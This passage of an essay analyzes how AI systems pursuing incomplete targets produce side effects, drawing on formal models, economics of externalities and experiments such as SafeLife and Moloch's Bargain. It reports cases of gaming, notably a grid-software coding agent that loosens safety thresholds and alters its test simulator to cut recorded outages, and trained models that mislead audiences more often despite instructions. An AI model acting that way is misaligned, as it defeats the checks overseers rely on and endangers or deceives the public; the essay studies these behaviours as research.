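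*Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its floor now and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. It holds from (3, 3), since no state without y is worth more than 4.25, but not from (2, 2). Where it holds, pursuing the target to the end leaves people worse off than when they started.

Some cases meet neither condition. Suppose the limit is x + y ≤ 5, value is x + 2y and the target is y. Starting from (2, 2), the system moves to (0, 5). The unmentioned attribute, x, falls to its floor, but value rises from 6 to 10, the maximum possible. Measuring only side effects would show a loss, even though people's overall welfare had risen substantially.

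Another defect of compactness, according to Neth, is that it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. An S-shaped function of x + y ranks every state exactly as x + y does, and the system still causes the same kind of failure, but the second theorem no longer applies. Neth's conditions avoid this problem because they depend only on how states are ranked.

However, Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. To know that it holds, someone has to know that nothing the system could provide would make up for losing, say, all readability. Neth defends it by arguing that the world is at least somewhat well-rounded and that there is some reason for the way things are. This defense resembles the argument that the status quo already suits people, and it is likewise stronger for a well-kept codebase than for a neglected one. But it does not require the present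 to be close to the best possible state.

### Slack

Comparing only the starting and final states leaves out what happens in between. At (3, 3), x and y use 8 + 8 = 16 of the 20 units of capacity, which leaves 4 units of slack. The system can raise x to about 3.58, where 2ˣ = 12, without lowering y. After that, every further increase in x lowers y.

| x | y | Capacity used | Value | Loss of y per further unit of x |
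|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | None until x = 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 | None until x = 3.58 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 | 9 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 | y is at its floor |

From (3, 3), value rises to 6.58, falls back to 6 at (4, 2), and then keeps falling. From (2, 2), the system can reach (4, 2) without changing y, which raises value from 4 to 6. It then gives up both units of y for the last quarter unit of x, and value falls almost back to 4.

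The harm comes late, and each further unit of x reduces y by more than the last. This differs from a steady bias, where each action does the same small amount of damage. A trial that ended while there was still slack would show a gain on the target and no side effect, even if a longer run of the same system would reduce y to zero. Evidence that side effects are harmless is therefore weak unless the researchers know how much slack was left.

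The general model doesn't guarantee that a system uses up slack first, so a system could lower y unnecessarily on its way to the same final state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a system *efficient* if it changes other attributes no more than its current score requires. They prove that an efficient system can reliably help people for a while if its proxy covers the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of capacity. People then have to change the proxy when different attributes come to add the most.

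They also consider a system that holds every unmentioned attribute constant. With a suitable proxy, all its gains are then gains in utility. In Neth's example, it would stop at (3.58, 3) or (4, 2), having used only the slack. But someone would have to track everything people value, and as Neth says, people who could measure all of it would hardly need a proxy. Neth also considers stopping the system when things start to get worse. It would then stop at the same two points, as long as people could tell that value was falling and the effects weren't delayed.

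Total capacity can also grow, which gives some support to Hanson's view. Suppose AI raises the limit from 20 to 65 and the system uses all of it for x. x reaches 6, which makes people as well off as they were at (3, 3), though with no y. With a limit of 1,000, value is about 10, while the best possible value is 18. People gain from the growth, but they also fall further short of the best possible outcome.

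That works only because enough x can replace y. If value were x multiplied by y, a world with no y would be worth nothing however much x it had, and growth in capacity wouldn't help. So Hanson's expectation is more plausible for things that people can trade off or buy back than for things they can't do without.

### When the target brings other things with it

A small change to the example shows that the harmful direction comes from assuming that x and y compete. Suppose each unit of x gained after the start now also produces k units of y. People can still make y directly, and the limit of 20 now applies to x and the y they make directly. Everything else stays the same.

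The system still stops all direct production of y and ends with x at 4.25. Starting from (3, 3), x rises by 1.25, so y ends at 1.25k. Starting from (2, 2), x rises by 2.25, so y ends at 2.25k.

| Start | Starting value | By-product per unit of x (k) | Final y | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4.25 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 1 | 1.25 | 5.50 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 3 | 3.74 | 7.99 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4.25 |
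| (2, 2) | 4 | 1 | 2.25 | 6.50 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 3 | 6.74 | 10.99 |

With k = 3, y rises from either starting point, although the system gives y no more weight than before. The side effect changes from negative to positive when k passes about 2.4 for a start at (3, 3), and about 0.9 for a start at (2, 2). The threshold is lower at (2, 2) because more slack lets x grow further and there is less direct production of y to lose. A by-product too small to reverse the sign still reduces the harm.

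Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem still holds for direct production of y, which falls to its minimum, but not for y itself, because the system can't eliminate the by-product without giving up some x.

Both patterns could plausibly occur in a codebase. An agent that splits up a long function to find a bug may make the code easier to read without spending any time on readability. Another agent might copy the function, patch the copy and leave the next programmer with two versions. Both fixes pass the test, and the messy one doesn't necessarily save time, since a clean fix sometimes takes no longer to write. The model doesn't show which pattern is more common.

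Economists have long studied the same distinction in human work. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) considers a worker who divides effort between tasks an employer can measure and tasks the employer can't. If effort on one task makes effort on the other harder, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. If effort on one task makes the other easier, the same bonus increases effort on both.

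Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage even when one of the tasks is easy to measure. This is consistent with Hanson's point that employers can limit their losses if they foresee the problem, but a fixed wage also requires a worker who will do a reasonable job on both tasks without a bonus. Habits that a language model picks up from human-written code may similarly lead a coding agent to write tidy code without being rewarded for it. If so, heavy training on tests alone could weaken those habits where tidiness takes extra effort.

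### How far the system pushes

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) links whether the outcome is good or bad to how capable the system is. In the paper's model, an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings does little harm, because causing a disaster takes skill. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and stays on the ground. A highly capable robot that maximizes an arbitrary objective would change the world to whatever state scores best, which would probably be much worse for people than the present one.

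The fallen robot can be reconciled with the geometric model, in which random changes are harmful on average. The robot barely changes anything that people value, so it resembles a very short step, while a capable optimizer can take much longer ones.

Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that manages the software for an electricity grid. Its target is based on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Recorded outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The safety margin corresponds to y, since the agent uses it up to improve the score.

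Marklund and colleagues' conclusion that the effects are harmful again depends on an assumption, which is that the present is much better than what an agent would typically produce by optimizing an objective unrelated to human preferences. Under a similar assumption, they also prove that a safe objective would have to contain a great deal of information about what people want. The main version of that proof treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a similar one. They extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes but still treat the groups as independent, which makes human preferences harder to convey than they probably are.

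They also find that, under a fairly weak condition, an objective containing only a little information about people's preferences can leave people better off than at the start, as long as the agent optimizes it gently enough. In Neth's example, value likewise rises as x goes from 3 to 3.58 and falls afterwards. Pursuing an incomplete target can therefore help people at first but harm them if the system pursues it to the end.

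### Places the system does not care about

A system with plenty of other resources might leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, test this idea with a model that divides the universe into regions. At each step, an agent distributes its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions can use up resources or produce more. Its total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's final state. The agent is indifferent to a region if every outcome there has the same utility.

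More resources never hurt this agent, because it can leave them unused. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term *cheap lunch* for a way of extracting resources from a region the agent is indifferent to that returns at least the resources it uses, as a solar panel eventually returns the energy that went into building it. If the method needs only resources that the agent's current plan leaves idle, adding it to the plan can't lower the agent's utility, and raises it if the extra resources make something better possible elsewhere. Indifference to a region therefore gives the agent no reason to spare it.

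According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper: "Formalizing convergent instrumental goals"* (2015), highly capable agents almost always try to extract resources from such regions if those resources are worth more than the ones used to extract them. Extracting ten units of energy is worthwhile if it uses four units, but not if it uses twelve. Abundance elsewhere protects a region only if it makes extra resources useless, because an agent that can act everywhere doesn't have to choose between easily extracted sources. The model also predicts that agents will trade only when they gain more by trading than by taking the resources by force or other means.

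The model contains no human values, so it shows that the agent takes resources from a region, but not that this harms anyone. Solar panels on empty desert use land that nobody needed, while the same panels on farmland displace a crop. The difference is slack, as in Neth's example. The model also gives a reason to expect an agent to look for slack everywhere and to keep extracting resources after the slack runs out, as long as doing so still benefits the agent.

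Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that such results depend on agents that care about very little else. Thorstad has many uses for money but also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even if escape were certain. Developers choose how they train their systems, so anyone who predicts disaster has to show that the systems will lack similar concerns.

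This is a good objection to the claim that AI systems will strip the whole world of resources. It is weaker against the claim about unsteered side effects, because no objective covers those effects. When developers decide what a system should care about, they are likely to think of theft and killing, but much less likely to think of maintaining an old refund routine. The next test will keep taking priority over that maintenance for as long as both need the same hours.

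## Where the comparison with economic externalities holds and where it fails

Factories once filled the air with smoke because using the air cost them nothing. AI systems might use up other free resources in the same way. Developers reward a system for reaching a target within a limited time, so training favors whatever helps it reach the target at no expense to the user. Spare capacity and shared resources are often free to the user, so systems keep drawing on them until they run out, and other people bear the loss.

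In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of competition for resources, a single system divides a limited capacity. The comparison with pollution adds many users, each of whom bears only part of the harm from what they take. This gives a reason why the people who could stop the damage might not. Economists have also measured real externalities, so we can check whether they are mostly harmful and how often people correct them.

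### Unpaid costs and shared resources

The economist Arthur Pigou analyzed unpaid costs in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). A factory that pays for its coal but not for its neighbors' illnesses burns more coal than it would if it paid for both. Pigou proposed taxing such a factory by the harm that one more unit of smoke causes, and subsidizing activities that benefit outsiders.

In 1960 Ronald Coase pointed out that the two sides could also bargain. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) adopts the usual reading of his argument, that rational parties will reach the best arrangement by themselves if property rights are well defined and there are no transaction costs. Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other party, negotiating and enforcing the deal.

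For example, a company's coding agents might slow down a test server that it shares with a neighboring firm. The extra use is worth $50 a day to the company and costs the neighbor $80 a day. If the neighbor has a right to a fast server, the company would have to pay at least $80 a day for permission, so it stops. If the company has a right to the extra use, the neighbor can pay it $60 a day to stop, and both come out ahead. The slowdown ends in both cases, and the law only determines whether the neighbor has to pay for that.

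Bargaining is harder when many people share a resource. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin described herders on an open pasture. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it but bears only a small part of the harm from overgrazing, so everyone adds cows until the pasture fails. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that communities can prevent this. Some had kept fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems productive for generations, often by limiting what each member could take and watching one another.

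### A stock that renews itself

A simple model shows when shared use does lasting damage. Suppose a lake has room for 100 units of fish. When it holds S units, the fish increase over the next period by

0.4 × S × (1 − S/100),

and people take a fixed number of units. Growth is slow when there are few fish left to breed, and also when the lake is nearly full. It is fastest at S = 50, where the stock renews itself by 10 units. In the table, the lake starts full.

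| Units taken each period | Stock after 10 periods | After 20 | After 30 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86 | 85 | 85 | Settles near 85 |
| 9 | 70 | 67 | 66 | Settles near 66 |
| 10 | 65 | 59 | 57 | Falls slowly towards 50 |
| 11 | 60 | 49 | 37 | Runs out in period 40 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Runs out in period 8 |

If each boat takes one unit, nine boats can fish the lake forever, but eleven will empty it, even though the eleventh does exactly what the first does. A researcher who measured the effect of adding a sixth boat would find that the stock settled near 82 instead of 85 and that the other boats caught as much as before. That finding would be correct but of little use for predicting what happens when the number of boats doubles.

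The model also shows why a short-run target matters. During the first 30 periods, every boat catches 30 units whether there are nine boats or eleven. If developers scored a fishing system over 30 periods, restraint would not raise its score, and the lake would run out of fish after scoring ended.

Correction can also come too late. If the eleven boats reduce their total catch to 9 after period 31, the stock recovers. If they wait one more period, the stock falls below 34 units, where it grows by less than 9, so a catch of 9 will empty the lake even though a full lake could support it forever. Bad luck can have the same effect. With nine boats and a stock of 66, a disease that killed half the fish would leave fewer than 34 units, and the usual catch would then empty the lake.

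Many shared resources, unlike a lake, recover as soon as overuse stops. If agents overload a test server on Monday, they cause delays, but if they stop overnight, the server is as fast as ever on Tuesday, because its capacity doesn't depend on how much was left the day before. A community of volunteers who maintain free software is more like the fishery. New volunteers often join because of the people already there, and those who burn out may never return. The externality argument therefore gives more reason to expect lasting damage to the volunteer community than to the server.

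### What economists have measured

Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011), in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, estimated the damage that each American industry's air pollution caused in 2002. For each of 10,000 sources, they added one ton of a pollutant to a model of the country's air and calculated the dollar value of the extra deaths, illnesses, crop losses and other damage. They then multiplied the damage per ton by the source's actual emissions.

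The total was $184 billion a year. The table compares some industries' damage with their value added, which is an industry's sales minus the cost of the goods and services it buys from others.

| Industry | Damage, in billions of dollars a year | Damage divided by value added |
|---|---|---|
| Coal-fired power | 53.4 | 2.20 |
| Crop production | 15.3 | 0.34 |
| Livestock production | 14.8 | 0.56 |
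| Truck transportation | 9.2 | 0.10 |
| Waste incineration | 4.9 | 6.72 |
| Sewage treatment | 2.1 | 4.69 |

In seven industries the damage was clearly larger than the value added. According to the American Economic Association's *Executive Summary* of the study, this means they pollute more than they would if they had to pay for the damage. It doesn't mean the country would be better off without them.

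These estimates depend heavily on the value assigned to early deaths, which account for 94% of the damage from coal plants. Under different assumptions about health and the value of a life, the ratio for coal ranged from 0.8 to 5.6, but the ranking of industries barely changed.

Air is unpriced for almost everyone, but a few activities caused most of the damage. Coal plants alone caused more than a quarter of it, while six of the 19 sectors, including finance and education, caused almost none. Being able to release sulfur dioxide helps a power company a lot but is no use to an insurance office. An unpriced resource therefore leads to heavy damage only when using it up helps with the work.

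The study counted only damage from air pollution, so it could not have found that an industry's externalities were beneficial. Sewage plants have one of the worst ratios in the table, but they exist to keep waste out of rivers, and their accounts may understate the value of this. Muller and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave the missing benefits to a fuller set of accounts.

Research has produced large benefits for people other than the innovators. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices. Much of this benefit is not strictly an externality, however, because customers who buy a cheaper product are party to the sale.

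Benefits to other firms fit the definition better. A company's research can help firms that use similar technology, and it can hurt firms that sell similar products by taking their customers. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) estimated both effects, using changes in tax incentives for research to separate the effects of research from other causes. The benefits were larger, and the total return to society was at least twice the return to the company that paid for the research.

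Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, explain that the method separates the two effects by treating firms as close in technology if they patent in the same fields, and as close rivals if they sell in the same industries. Using 1,985 firms and data up to 2015, they estimate that the return on additional research was 58% for society and 14% for the company paying for it, so about three-quarters of the return went to others. The method could have found a lower return for society than for the company if firms had mainly been taking one another's customers.

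Estimates for research in general are also high. Innovation Growth Lab's evidence review, *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), reports that each £1 spent on research and development can produce £5 to £20 of value for society.

### Whether harms are more likely to stay unpriced

According to one argument, externalities will be mostly harmful even if production creates equal amounts of benefit and harm, because a producer gains by charging for a benefit and loses by paying for a harm. The owner of a beautiful garden may put up a fence and sell tickets, but has no similar reason to find and pay neighbors who dislike the garden's pesticide.

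Suppose a business has ten side effects worth +1 each to other people and ten worth −1 each, for a total of zero. If the owner starts charging full value for four of the benefits, the remaining unpaid effects add up to −4. Outsiders are worse off because they pay for those four benefits, but the business is no more harmful to society as a whole, since the benefits still exist.

The measurements support only part of this argument. Companies try to charge for the benefits of their research, and patents exist largely to help them, but in the study by Lucking and colleagues most of the return still went to others. It is hard to charge for a benefit spread over thousands of strangers, just as it is hard to recover damages in court for a harm spread that widely. If the business had started with 30 benefits and ten harms, charging for four of the benefits would still leave outsiders with a total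 of +16. The asymmetry lowers the total, but whether the total is positive or negative also depends on what the activity produced in the first place.

The pollution and research figures can't settle whether externalities in general are positive or negative, because economists chose to study air pollution expecting harm and research expecting benefits. The studies do show that large externalities exist in both directions, and that the sign depends more on the type of activity than on whether its effects are external.

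An AI system's work can resemble either case. Suppose an agent encounters a bug in a free software library and could pass the same test with either of two changes. Fixing the library helps every other program that uses it, although only one company paid for the fix. Copying the library into the user's codebase to avoid the bug may help only that user and leave one more copy for someone to maintain.

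### Where AI side effects resemble pollution

When a company trains or pays an agent only for passing tests, the effects on anyone else are unpriced, which is the same problem Pigou described for other products. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2023), a law article on large risks from AI, argues that organizations building AI systems don't bear the costs of harms that spread through society, so they have little incentive to install adequate safeguards.

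The harm may also be spread too thinly for anyone to object. If an agent saves its user $50 by sending an unclear message to 10,000 people, and each of them loses a cent's worth of time, the total loss is $100. The message does more harm than good, but nobody will complain about a cent, and the sender may not even know about the loss.

The similarity is closest when many AI systems draw on one shared resource. Each company can correctly say that its own agents take very little, as each boat takes only one unit from the lake. AI makes the limit easier to cross because adding another agent is quicker and cheaper than building another boat. But many shared resources now have spare capacity, and some, like the test server, recover as soon as demand falls. We can't infer from the comparison with pollution how close any particular resource is to its limit.

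### Serving the user and serving society

Some AI side effects aren't externalities, because they fall on the user. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes *direct alignment*, in which a system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator (the person or organization that runs it), from *social alignment*, in which its goals are consistent with those of society, counting everyone the system affects.

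In one of their examples, Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network and trains it to keep users engaged. The system also makes users more politically polarized. If this dismays Mark, the system has failed in direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he knows about the polarization and changes nothing, the system is doing what its operator wants, and it has failed in social alignment.

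The side effect is the same in both versions, but the remedy is different. A dismayed Mark already wants to fix the system and may only need to know what it is doing and how to change it. An indifferent Mark needs an outside reason, such as a law, a tax or public pressure. The comparison with pollution fits the indifferent Mark, but not a company whose coding agent leaves a mess in the company's own repository, because the company itself will have to deal with the mess. If the mess keeps growing, probably either nobody there has noticed it or the people who decide will have left by the time it causes trouble.

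The argument that harms are more likely to stay unpriced also fails here. When a company's agent happens to make its code clearer, the company benefits without having to charge anyone. It loses when the agent makes the code more confusing, so it has the same kind of reason to encourage the first effect as to prevent the second.

Most of the externalities Korinek and Balwit describe are harms such as surveillance, manipulation and unfair hiring, but one of their examples is a tool for scientific discovery whose benefits to society far exceed what its developer earns. They don't think society should aim to remove every externality. A system that creates a lot of value while displacing some jobs may be worth having if someone has properly weighed the losses.

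A count of harms can easily leave out benefits to other people, as lost jobs also show. When AI reduces demand for some kind of work, wages for that work fall. Economists call this a *pecuniary externality* because it works through prices. The workers earn less, but the people who buy their services also pay less, so the workers' lost wages are not the net loss to society. The change may still be bad, for instance because it increases inequality.

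### Changing what the system wants

A government usually can't stop factory owners from wanting profit, so it changes what is profitable. AI developers, however, can change what a system pursues. Korinek and Balwit note that economists usually take a worker's goals as given and look for incentives that make the worker serve the employer anyway, while AI developers can try to give the system suitable goals from the start.

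AI side effects could be much easier to correct than air pollution. If a developer finds that its agents leave unused files behind, one change to their training or instructions may reach every copy within days. Reducing air pollution meant changing thousands of power plants, vehicles and farms with different owners.

The advantage depends on the people in charge wanting the change. Mark could tell his system to avoid polarizing content, but if that reduced engagement and revenue, he would have the same reason to refuse as a factory owner has not to install a filter. Mark's interests would then sustain the externality, however easy his system is to change. A developer also has to know which change to make, and a mistaken one spreads to every copy as quickly as a good one.

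It also isn't always clear what society would want the system to do. Korinek and Balwit point out that there is no general way to turn many people's preferences into one consistent ranking of outcomes, and that larger groups usually agree on less. They suggest that systems follow widely shared preferences, such as saving lives. People are less likely to agree on questions such as how much a shared service may slow down so that one company can finish its work sooner.

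### Correction by price and law

The harm from air pollution in the United States did not keep growing in line with the economy. *Long-Run Environmental Accounting in the U.S. Economy* estimates that air pollution damage fell from about 30% of national output after the Second World War to under 10% in 2016. The damage grew faster than output before Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, and more slowly than output afterwards. Other things also changed after 1970, so the Act may not explain all of the change.

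This weakens the use of pollution to argue that unpriced harms accumulate without limit, but it offers only limited reassurance. People had lived with smoke for generations before the Act. Even in 2002, according to Muller and colleagues, a ton of sulfur dioxide from most coal plants did more damage than it would have cost to prevent. The government already limited these emissions through tradable permits, but the limit was too high. The researchers estimate that an efficient limit would have reduced the damage by about $30 billion a year.

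An effect is no longer unsteered once a law or a price discourages it. The decline in air pollution therefore shows what can happen after people start steering a harm, and the decades before 1970 are a better guide to unsteered effects.

Correction can be quick when the damage is obvious and one organization has the power to act. Kolt describes how Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another's questions, banned ChatGPT-written answers within a week of the chatbot's release. Many of the answers looked right but were wrong, and there were too many to check one by one.

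Harms are harder to correct when responsibility is divided. Korinek and Balwit write that a harm can persist because operators break existing rules or because the rules don't cover something new that AI has made possible. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that belong to one organization, agents from several organizations under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. One organization can change all of its own agents, but a failure on the open internet may come from the way several organizations' agents interact, and none of those organizations may be able to fix it alone.

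### Whether AI agents make bargaining easier

AI agents might also help people correct externalities by making it cheaper to bargain. Some economists have speculated that agents could greatly reduce transaction costs and write detailed agreements for the people they represent, which *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes as a "Coasean Singularity".

Suppose the $80 daily loss from the test server falls on 1,000 people, who lose eight cents each, instead of on one neighboring firm. If each negotiation takes a dollar's worth of someone's time, dealing with everyone costs $1,000, far more than the slowdown does. If an agent can handle each negotiation for half a cent, the total is $5. The company loses $50 by stopping and the others gain $80, so the $30 difference now covers the negotiations and leaves enough for a deal.

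Easy negotiation doesn't guarantee an agreement. If the company has a right to use the server, the 1,000 people have to pay it to stop. If it stops, each of them gets a faster server whether or not they contributed, so each does best by letting the others pay. Agents that faithfully represent these people may refuse to contribute for the same reason.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds a similar obstacle in a model where firms replace more workers with machines than is best for the firms collectively. Giving each worker an AI agent that bargains with the employer reduces the excess automation in the model but doesn't eliminate it. The remaining excess is proportional to 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of firms. This factor is 0 with one firm, 0.5 with two, and 0.99 with a hundred, so bargaining inside each firm achieves less when there are many competitors.

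Bargaining between the firms doesn't solve the problem either. Each firm does better by automating too much, whatever the others do, so it has a reason to break any agreement. *The AI Layoff Trap* concludes that even free negotiation would fail, because the obstacle is these incentives and not transaction costs.

Enforceable contracts could help with broken promises. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* develops ways for language-model agents to negotiate and carry out contracts, some written in formal terms and some in ordinary language. It also introduces bargaining tasks that test whether self-interested agents cooperate, and notes that agents who bargain over several resources at once can find trades that benefit all of them, which isn't possible when they are only dividing a fixed sum. But a contract between agents can protect only the people those agents represent.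 Two companies' agents could reach a deal that benefits both companies and harms a third party.

Automation can also make bargaining fail in new ways. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of a creator's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a customer's agent that leaves after two. Both sides would have accepted the discounted price, but the agents never reach it. In another example, a dozen agents ask to license the same work at once. The creator's agent treats this as a sign of high demand and raises the price, and the buyers' agents refuse to pay.

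Agents may repeat the same failure thousands of times, where a person might notice the problem and call someone. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) therefore counts model errors, failed protocols and gaps in auditing as coordination costs, alongside the older costs of searching, bargaining and enforcement. It argues that the same technology could spread its benefits widely or concentrate them, depending on the institutions around it.

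AI agents probably make some bargains possible that used to cost too much. This is most likely when there are only a few identifiable parties, their rights are clear and the loss is known. Cheaper bargaining helps much less when many people share the benefit of a deal, and not at all when the people who are losing don't know it.

### Effects that nobody measures

Taxes, lawsuits and bargains all require somebody to notice an effect and link it to a cause. Doing this for air pollution took a great deal of work. Muller and colleagues relied on a national inventory of emissions, a model of how winds and chemical reactions spread them, and long-running health research, including a study that followed people in nearly 200 cities. Without such work, a death from fine particles looks like any other death from heart or lung disease.

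Leaving out a single effect can change the conclusion. In Muller and colleagues' main results, which exclude carbon dioxide, natural gas plants caused damage worth 0.34 times their value added. When they included carbon dioxide, which they had data on only for power plants, the ratio for gas rose to 1.30, so the damage exceeded the value added.

Measurement of AI side effects is at a much earlier stage. Kadam's review found that most studies of ways to improve AI-written code measure only the quality they set out to improve. A developer who relied on them could not tell what else had changed, and so would have no reason to correct it.

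Some effects are especially likely to go unnoticed. A small loss for each of a million people may not show up in anyone's accounts. Confusing code may cause no trouble until someone has to change it years later, when the resulting delay is hard to trace to a particular agent. If every company adopts similar agents at about the same time, there may be no unaffected companies left for comparison, so a general decline could look normal.

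Benefits can go unmeasured for the same reasons. A programmer who learns a useful technique from code that another company's agent published is unlikely to tell that company. An unmeasured effect therefore isn't necessarily harmful, but if it is, people can't correct it, and the harm can keep growing.

Correcting the side effects people measure can make unmeasured ones worse. A factory taxed on its smoke may start washing its waste into a river if nobody charges for that. Similarly, a company might penalize its coding agent for long patches because they are hard to review. The agent could respond by leaving out needless changes, which would help, but it could also pack the same logic into fewer, denser lines. The company would then measure shorter patches even though its code had become harder to read.

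## Experiments with AI agents whose targets leave something out

In an experiment, researchers can choose exactly what an agent's target leaves out and then measure how the agent affects what was omitted. But they also design the agent's environment, and that design may determine in advance whether the side effects are harmful.

### Grids with a harmful short cut

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced some of the first standard tests of side effects. In one of them, an agent on a small grid earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and loses a point for every step, so it does best by taking the shortest route. A box stands in the way. The shortest route pushes the box where the agent can never retrieve it, while a slightly longer route leaves room to push it back. A second score, which the agent can't see, deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall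 and 10 if it ends up in a corner.

In tests of this kind, two standard learning agents did well on the visible score and poorly on the hidden one. Leike and colleagues expected this because the agents were not designed to deal with the hidden score.

The result confirms that an indifferent agent will take a harmful shortcut if there is one. It can't show how often shortcuts are harmful, because the designers chose where to put the box. They could have put it in a doorway, where the shortest route would push it clear, and the same indifferent agent would have had a helpful side effect. By running more agents through the level, we would learn more about the agents, but not about how often shortcuts are harmful elsewhere. Estimating that frequency requires a sample of situations that nobody chose for their side effects, which no designed environment can provide.

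A later test called SafeLife comes closer. According to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), the gridworlds have a handful of preset levels with one side effect each, while SafeLife's randomly generated levels offer many opportunities for side effects, with consequences that unfold over time.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tests agents in a world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbors are alive. Removing one cell can set off changes far away. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells, but nothing for sparing the green patterns, which are often fragile. To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley ran a copy of each level without the agent and calculated how much the green cells in one version would have to be rearranged to match those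 in the other.

Agents trained only to score points caused large side effects. The damage fell by 30–50% early in training, as the agents learned to focus on their goals, then stopped falling even though they kept getting better at the task. It seems that the agents became less clumsy but still did the damage that came with pursuing points. In some levels, for instance, an agent can reach the exit through a chaotic yellow pattern that soon grows back or through a green one that doesn't, and the green route is much easier. The early improvement also qualifies Marklund and colleagues' example of an untrained robot that falls over and does little harm, since here the least trained agents did the most harm.

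SafeLife measures how much an agent disturbs its surroundings, but not whether the disturbance is good or bad, because any difference from the untouched level counts against the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley also chose training levels that would produce "abundant side effects", so the size of the side effects partly reflects that choice.

Penalizing agents for every cell that differed from its starting state backfired, much as it did in the sushi restaurant. In levels where some cells kept producing new life at random, the penalized agents disturbed the yellow patterns more than unpenalized agents did.

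### Winning sales, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used measures that could fall as well as rise. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another model played an audience of twenty people, who picked their favorite of two messages at a time. El and Zou then trained the writers on the winning messages, either alone or with the audience's comments. A separate model checked each message against the original product description, biography or article.

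The gain in the table is how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained model exceeded 50%. Where there are two figures, the second is for training that included the comments.

| Task | Model | Gain, in percentage points | Misleading or false messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4% and 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 6.3 and 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4% and 2.6% |
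| Elections | Qwen | 2.4 and 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0% and 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.2 and 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% and 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 5.4 and 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0% and 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.8 and 2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6% and 5.5% |

The models got better at their targets in all twelve cases, and misleading messages increased in ten. El and Zou separately measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behavior in the posts, and both rose every time. When each combination of model and measure is counted once, nine of the ten got worse. That would happen by chance about 1% of the time if the ten were independent, but they share two models and three sets of messages, so the evidence is weaker than that.

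The increases were small in absolute terms. Qwen's largest increase, which El and Zou report as 188.6%, was about three more misleading posts per hundred. In one example, a trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article reported at least 78 deaths.

In the table, larger gains in success also do not consistently come with larger losses in honesty. In sales, Qwen's success barely improved, yet it misled customers more often, while Llama gained about six points and misled them about as often as before. On social media, Llama began with far more false posts than Qwen, and training narrowed the gap. Perhaps the audience favored posts with a certain amount of invention, and training moved each model up or down toward that amount, depending on where it started, but two models are too few to tell.

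The side effects were also partly steered. Training rewarded only the audience's choice, but the prompts told the models to stay truthful, so deception usually increased despite an explicit instruction. This is more worrying than an increase in something the prompts hadn't mentioned. People also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so its success wasn't confined to simulated customers. But El and Zou looked only for harms, so they would have missed it if training had also made the messages clearer.

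### A reserve that four agents share

If the externality argument is right, damage should increase when many agents draw on one resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which groups of language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or an environment they can pollute. All but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and the highest survival rate was below 54%.

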